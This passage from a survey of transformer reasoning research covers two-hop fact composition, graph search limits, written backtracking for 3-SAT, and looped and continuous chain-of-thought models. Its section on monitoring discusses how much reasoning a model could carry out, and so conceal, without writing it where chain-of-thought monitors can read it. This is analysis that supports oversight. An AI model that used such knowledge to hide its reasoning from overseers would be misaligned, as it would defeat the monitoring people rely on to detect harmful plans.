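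Models can even fail at two hops for reasons unrelated to depth. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, trained an eight-layer model similar to GPT-2 on all the individual facts and left 5% of them out of the two-hop training questions. The model learned to combine the other facts, but its accuracy on two-hop questions built from the omitted 5% stayed near zero.

Earlier studies had found that such models look up the first fact in lower layers and the second in upper layers. Venuto and Venuto suspected that the left-out facts had never appeared in training in a form suited to the second look-up. They added a copy of every fact with a placeholder token that moved the fact to the position of the second fact in a two-hop question. The model then answered the new questions correctly, with the same architecture and no additional two-hop examples.

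Giving only the left-out facts in the new format did not work, and neither did removing the two-hop questions. The model apparently needs both examples of combining facts and a shared format that connects the left-out facts to the others. The study shows that a failure can have causes other than a depth limit, but because it covers only two hops, it does not show how many hops such a model could handle.

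### Why the ceilings differ

Training can fall far short of what is possible in theory. Ma and Sojoudi's eight-layer construction looks ahead 33 steps, while Xu and colleagues' eight-layer model learned to look ahead three. The training conditions explain much of the remaining variation between experiments:

| Model and task | What it learned to produce | Lengths in training | Longest success in one forward pass |
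|---|---|---|---|
| Saparov and colleagues, six layers, varied graphs | next node | 1 to 20, mixed | 20 |
| Xu and colleagues, eight layers, stars | first node | one | 3 |
| Xu and colleagues, Qwen3-32B, stars | first node | one | 5 in training, 8 in testing |
| Huang, Nickell and colleagues, Qwen3-0.6B, proofs | next step | gradually increasing | 256 |
| Yao and colleagues, GPT-2, stored facts | final answer | one | 4, the longest tested |

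The first two models received the same kind of supervision, a single correct node per problem. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the mixture of lengths in Saparov and colleagues' data, much as Frydenlund does. But Saparov and colleagues also used no causal mask and nearly 9,000 times as many different examples, so we can't tell from this comparison alone which of these mattered. Frydenlund's experiments suggest that the mixture and the mask both matter, since either adding shorter arms or keeping each arm's edges in order made small stars learnable.

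The graph family matters too, because a star graph lacks the shorter searches that probably helped the tree model learn. Xu and colleagues also describe their graphs as undirected, so a model tracing the path backwards may have to avoid returning to the node it has just left, which the tree model did not have to do.

A model that stores facts in its weights may need to make them available in a later layer for each further hop. That could explain why mixing lengths helped Yao and colleagues' model less than it helped models that search a graph in the prompt, where every layer can read the same edges.

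### What the limits mean for monitoring

Xu and colleagues relate their results to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which overseers read a model's written reasoning to detect harmful plans or deception. If a task takes more steps than a model can carry out in one forward pass, the model has to write some of them down, where a monitor can read them. Xu and colleagues cite work suggesting that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to complete the task.

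The main argument depends on similar limits holding for other kinds of reasoning. Xu and colleagues point to failures of implicit reasoning in other domains but leave the question open. In an appendix, they call written reasoning "a fundamental necessity" for complex multi-step tasks. Their experiments don't support this stronger claim, because they measure what models learn from final answers to problems of a single length.

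Models trained with a curriculum or the corrective objective did much more without writing anything down. Xu and colleagues respond to such results that leading developers do not usually train models with special objectives for latent reasoning. This is a reasonable point about methods that deliberately remove written steps, but it applies less well to a mixture of easy and hard problems, which ordinary training data may contain without anyone planning it.

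A limit measured on star graphs is therefore not a safe estimate of what a model can conceal on another task. Before relying on such a limit, a developer could fine-tune the model to answer the relevant kind of problem directly, starting with short versions and adding longer ones, and then measure where it fails.

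## More steps through repeated layers and written reasoning

A transformer with few layers can carry out many dependent steps if it runs those layers more than once. It can write an intermediate result as a token for the next forward pass to read, or it can feed the vectors from its last layer back into its first before it writes anything. Theorists have proved that simplified models can learn general methods that use either approach through training. Experiments show that additional passes let models solve longer problems, but a method learned on small problems often fails on much larger ones.

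### Writing the path backwards first

Brinkmann and colleagues' tree model had to trace the path back from the goal before it could write its first node. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* describes a model that instead writes out the path from the goal to the root and then reverses it. The paper proves that a one-layer model with two attention heads can learn this procedure through gradient descent.

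Each edge enters the model as one vector with three slots, for the edge's source, its target and a stage marker. Two more vectors, one for the root and one for the goal, hold the node in the second slot and have a blank first slot. The goal's marker is "back", and all other markers in the prompt are "forward". Each output has the same three slots, and the model appends it to the input for use in later steps.

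One head, the path head, finds a vector whose second slot contains the current node and copies it with the first two slots swapped. The other, the stage head, supplies the marker. For the six-node tree, with goal 6 and root 1, the steps are:

| Step | Current node | Path head reads | Model writes | Marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | edge 5→6 | 6, 5 | back |
| 2 | 5 | edge 2→5 | 5, 2 | back |
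| 3 | 2 | edge 1→2 | 2, 1 | back |
| 4 | 1 | its note 2, 1 | 1, 2 | forward |
| 5 | 2 | its note 5, 2 | 2, 5 | forward |
| 6 | 5 | its note 6, 5 | 5, 6 | forward |

In step 2, both the edge 2→5 and the note 6, 5 have node 5 in the second slot. While the current marker is "back", the path head attends more to vectors marked "forward", so it reads the edge. After the marker changes, the head attends more to vectors marked "back", which are the notes from the way up.

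The stage changes to "forward" in step 4, when the current node is the root, node 1. The stage head gives a vector one point if its second slot contains the current node and one point if its first slot is blank. It adds about a quarter of a point if the vector's marker matches the current stage and subtracts the same amount if it doesn't. At node 1, the root's vector in the prompt scores 1 + 1 − 0.25 = 1.75, while the goal's vector and the note 2, 1 score 1.25 each, so the stage head copies the root's marker, "forward". At every earlier node, the root's vector scores 0.75, which is too low for its marker to be copied. The model can identify the root because the prompt names it, so it doesn't need to detect that no edge leads there.

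A path with m edges takes 2m steps, each a single look-up. Reversed training worked on star graphs for the same reason. The proof covers training on perfect binary trees, all of the same depth, and the trained model also solves trees of other shapes and depths that use the same node labels. In an experiment, a model trained on trees of depth 3 had almost no error on 1,024 trees whose nodes had up to three children.

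One layer is enough only because each edge is already represented by a single vector. Ma and Sojoudi's lower bound for one-layer models applies when an edge's two ends are separate tokens. The training answers also included every step and marker, so the model did not have to discover the procedure it learned.

### Search learned from reward alone

In *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the same researchers trained a model without these worked answers. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries actions and training makes the actions in rewarded attempts more likely. The model explores a tree that is not in its prompt. At each node, it receives the node's label and type (inner node, wrong leaf or goal), then moves up to the parent or down to one of k children. It is rewarded only for reaching the goal,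 and repeating a move from the same node ends the attempt.

The paper proves that training produces a depth-first search that picks untried children at random. One head looks up the moves already made from the current node and lowers their scores. The other raises the score for moving up at a wrong leaf and lowers it at an inner node. With two children per node and invented values, the scores might be:

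| Situation | Left child | Right child | Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| New inner node | +1 | +1 | −2 |
| Left child already tried | −9 | +1 | −2 |
| Both children tried | −4 | −4 | −2 |
| Wrong leaf | −1 | −1 | +2 |

The penalty for tried moves is 10 in this example. When both children have been tried, the head divides its attention between the two earlier moves, so each gets only half the penalty, which is still enough to make moving up the best choice. With a total penalty of 4, both children would score −1 and the model would repeat a move.

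Trees of depth 1 can't reveal this problem, because one of the root's children is always the goal, so the model never has to leave a node after trying all its children. Yang and colleagues prove that after training only on trees of depth 1, the model's success rate on trees of depth l whose inner nodes each have k children is at most on the order of 1/k^(l−1). Further training on trees of depth 2 strengthens the penalty, and the model then almost always succeeds on deeper trees of this kind.

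The guarantee applies up to a maximum depth L chosen in advance, and the bound on the number of training steps grows in proportion to k^L. Yang and colleagues tested the theory on trees with three children per node, training on depths 1 and 2 and testing up to depth 4. The results largely agreed with it. Because the tree is hidden, the model could not look ahead, so the result is about remembering and backtracking, not about how far a model can search in one forward pass.

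### Written backtracking for logic problems

Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2024), in *Can Transformers Reason Logically?*, used written backtracking for satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values makes a formula true. They studied 3-SAT, in which a formula is a list of clauses that must all hold, and each clause joins up to three literals (variables or their negations) with "or". Unlike Horn deduction, which never requires guessing, 3-SAT is NP-complete, and every known method can take exponentially many steps in the worst case.

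The classic DPLL procedure guesses the value of a variable, deduces whatever follows, and returns to the last guess if it reaches a contradiction. Here is a small example:

```
Clause 1:  not A or not B or C
Clause 2:  not A or not B or not C
Clause 3:  A or B or C
```

At each step, the procedure can count how many literals in each clause are not yet false:

| Assignment so far | Clause 1 | Clause 2 | Clause 3 | Next step |
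|---|---|---|---|---|
| A true | 2 | 2 | 3 | guess B true |
| A, B true | 1 | 1 | 3 | deduce C true |
| A, B, C true | 1 | 0 | 3 | contradiction, go back |
| A true, B false | 2 | 2 | 2 | every clause holds |

If every literal in a clause is false, the assignment contradicts the clause. If all but one are false and the remaining literal has no value yet, that literal must be true. Attention can count the literals that are not false by taking the dot product of each clause's vector with the assignment's vector, so a single forward pass checks all the clauses in parallel.

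Pan and colleagues constructed a transformer with seven layers and five heads per layer that carries out DPLL this way for formulas with up to p variables. Its vectors get longer as p increases. It writes at most p · 2^(p+1) tokens, however many clauses there are. For 20 variables, that limit is about 42 million tokens, but in their tests the number never exceeded 8p · 2^(0.08p), which is about 485 for 20 variables. They compiled the construction into weights, and the resulting model correctly solved every test formula with 4 to 20 variables.

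They then trained ordinary language models with 70 and 160 million parameters on 500,000 formulas with written DPLL steps. On new formulas with the same numbers of variables as in training, the models correctly decided whether the formula was satisfiable more than 99% of the time, even when the formulas came from a different random generator. Many test formulas came in pairs that differed in a single literal but had opposite answers, so counting clauses or variables would not have distinguished them.

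Zhang and colleagues' BERT model, which had to answer without writing out steps, did far worse on problems from a different generator. The problems and models differ too much for a direct comparison, but the contrast fits the idea that models can learn a method from written steps that they don't learn from final answers alone.

This ability did not extend to larger formulas. Models trained on 6 to 10 variables, or on 11 to 15, were much less accurate on formulas outside that range. The models could write more steps for a larger formula, but each step still required a forward pass that compared the whole assignment with every clause. Pan and colleagues relate the failure to their construction, whose size depends on the number of variables, and to small errors in softmax attention. Saparov and colleagues' models likewise struggled to write out a search on larger graphs.

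### Repeating the same layers

Merrill and Sabharwal's construction for reachability can repeat the same block of layers because it uses the same operation each time it doubles the known distance. An ordinary transformer has to learn such an operation separately in each layer, as the tree model did with its deduction heads.

Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, tested whether sharing layers also helps models chain facts stored in their weights. Venuto and Venuto's ordinary transformer needed a second copy of each fact because the second look-up happens in later layers. A looped model uses the same layers on every pass, so it can use any stored fact at any hop.

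Kohli and colleagues trained models on 40,000 facts and kept 5% of them out of every two-hop training question. A model that ran its four layers once never learned to combine the held-out facts, and neither did an ordinary eight-layer model. A model that ran the same four layers twice learned to after about 7,000 epochs, and one that ran them four times took about 2,000.

To see where the eight-layer model failed, the researchers applied its output layer to its intermediate vectors, a technique called the logit lens. On the left-out questions, they could read off the correct intermediate entity, but the model did not complete the second look-up. This supports the explanation that the facts were missing from the later layers.

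For longer chains, training started with two hops and added one more each time the model reached 95% accuracy. Models learned chains of up to 13 hops with six loops and up to 16 with eight. This is about two hops per loop, so the range grew roughly in proportion to the number of loops rather than doubling with each one.

One model with a varying number of loops needed more than 1.3 million training updates to learn up to four hops, but few additional updates to reach 19 hops. Like Xu and colleagues' results, this suggests that learning the method is harder than extending it to more hops.

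Additional loops at test time extended the range further. Among models trained on chains of up to 12 hops, those trained with six loops reached 14 hops and those trained with eight reached 19. None did well on longer chains without the additional loops. But too many loops reduced accuracy, an effect called overthinking. The margin between the correct answer's logit and the highest wrong one rose to a peak and then declined, more slowly if the number of loops had varied during training.

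A model can reduce wasted loops by stopping when its prediction hardly changes from one loop to the next, but Kohli and colleagues found that this rule often stopped the model too soon. Results improved when they also required the model to be confident in its prediction.

### When extra loops cause errors

*Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains why extra loops can hurt in a simplified model of graph connectivity. The input is a matrix P in which each node divides a total weight of 1 between itself and its neighbours. With ideal model weights, each loop cubes the current matrix, so t loops carry out 3^t steps of spreading. Eventually, each node's weight is spread evenly over all the nodes connected to it, and none reaches unconnected nodes. The model counts two nodes as connected if their entry in the matrix is large enough compared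 with their diagonal entries.

Yang and colleagues prove that after training, the state after t loops has the form

$$H_t = E + \gamma^{(3^t-1)/2}\left(P^{3^t} - E\right)$$

Every entry of the matrix E is 1/N, where N is the number of nodes, so E treats all nodes as equally connected. Training adjusts a single number, γ. The model would compute the correct power of P if γ were exactly 1, but training settles on a value slightly below 1. This is because the weight has not quite evened out by the last training loop, and mixing in a small amount of E reduces the remaining error. The exponent roughly triples with every further loop, so this small bias eventually dominates.

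In one example, the model trained with three loops on eight separate paths of four nodes each. It was then tested on two separate paths of 16 nodes. With six loops it labelled every pair correctly, while too few loops missed connections and too many created false ones. The formula gives the following values for the factor in front of the parentheses, which is the share of the graph's structure that remains:

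| Loops | 3 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share remaining | 0.9998 | 0.994 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.22 |

On these graphs, false connections appear once the share falls below one third, which happens at eleven loops but not at ten. The theorem guarantees correct answers from six to ten loops. Three loops carry out 27 steps, more than the 15 edges between the ends of a path, but too little weight gets from one end to the other. A model therefore may not answer correctly at every distance it can reach.

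Training with more loops brings γ closer to 1. Under some conditions on the training graphs, the number of useful extra loops grows exponentially with how many more loops are used in training than those graphs require. But more loops can make training harder. From one starting point, models with up to four loops reached the best solution, while those with six or eight made almost no progress.

The proof assumes unlimited training data and a symmetric starting point, and the model has no softmax or MLP. Its weight matrices have one row for each node, so it can be tested on longer paths but not on graphs with more nodes. It is unclear whether the same mechanism causes the overthinking in Kohli and colleagues' models, because those models recall facts instead of spreading weight over a graph.

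### Looped language models

In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two looped language models, called Ouro, on ordinary text. The models have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and were trained with up to four loops.

In separate experiments with small models, looping did not increase the amount of factual knowledge a model could store, which was about 2 bits per parameter with or without loops. It did help with nested arithmetic that the models had to solve without writing intermediate results. On expressions with 24 operations, a three-layer model scored 11.0% when its layers ran once and 92.2% when they ran four times. An ordinary 12-layer model, which performs the same amount of computation as the looped model, scored 34.8%. Sharing weights therefore made this task easier to learn, beyond the benefit of depth. Looping six layers twice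 gave only 35.1%, so the benefit depends on how many layers are looped and how many times.

The large models gained little on two benchmarks from running more loops than in training, although this has worked on some synthetic tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the smaller model scored 41.2% with one loop, 67.5% with four and 64.5% with eight. On OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, a version of the smaller model trained to write out its reasoning scored 71.6% with four loops, 72.3% with five and 66.8% with eight. The same version of the larger model fell from 76.4% with four loops to 39.3% with eight.

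Continuous chain of thought combines looping with written steps. In Coconut, a method that Zhu and colleagues describe, the model's last-layer vector becomes the next input in place of a written token. Unlike a token, this vector can represent several nodes at once. In the six-node tree, a search from node 1 could represent nodes 2 and 3 in one vector, 4 and 5 in the next, and 6 in the third. It would reach the goal in three steps without choosing a branch, whereas a written depth-first search might visit 3 and 4 first. The vector has to be long enough to keep the nodes distinct, and the model has to learn to expand all of them together.

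### What each pass adds

These methods all increase the number of dependent steps, but they differ in what one pass can give the next:

| | Written steps | Repeated layers | Continuous chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional passes | one per token | one per loop | one per vector |
| Sent back to the first layer | one token | the vectors at all positions | one vector |
| What the model must learn | the next entry in a record | an update that also works on its own output | an update for several candidates at once |
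| How people can read the steps | directly | with probes or similar tools | with probes or similar tools |

Each loop updates every position, so many positions can combine their results in the same pass. The number of loops needed to determine connectivity therefore grows only with the logarithm of the distance, while writing out a path takes at least one token for each node. However, small errors in a loop's vectors carry over into the next loop and can build up, as they do when γ is slightly below 1. Written tokens avoid this because they are exact. A written step can still be wrong, but a model that has learned to backtrack can recover from a wrong guess.

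Written steps also let researchers check the method separately from the answer. Pan and colleagues compared every token their models wrote with the rules of DPLL. More than 99% of the answers were correct, but as few as 86% of the traces were completely valid for some combinations of training and test data, so a model can reach the right answer through a derivation that contains a mistake.

Researchers can apply a looped model's output layer after each loop, but this gives a provisional answer and not necessarily the reason for it. Kohli and colleagues could identify intermediate entities this way because they had built the questions and knew what to look for. Developers who rely on a limit on latent steps would also have to measure that limit at several loop counts, since the models trained on 12 hops reached 19 only when they ran for more loops.
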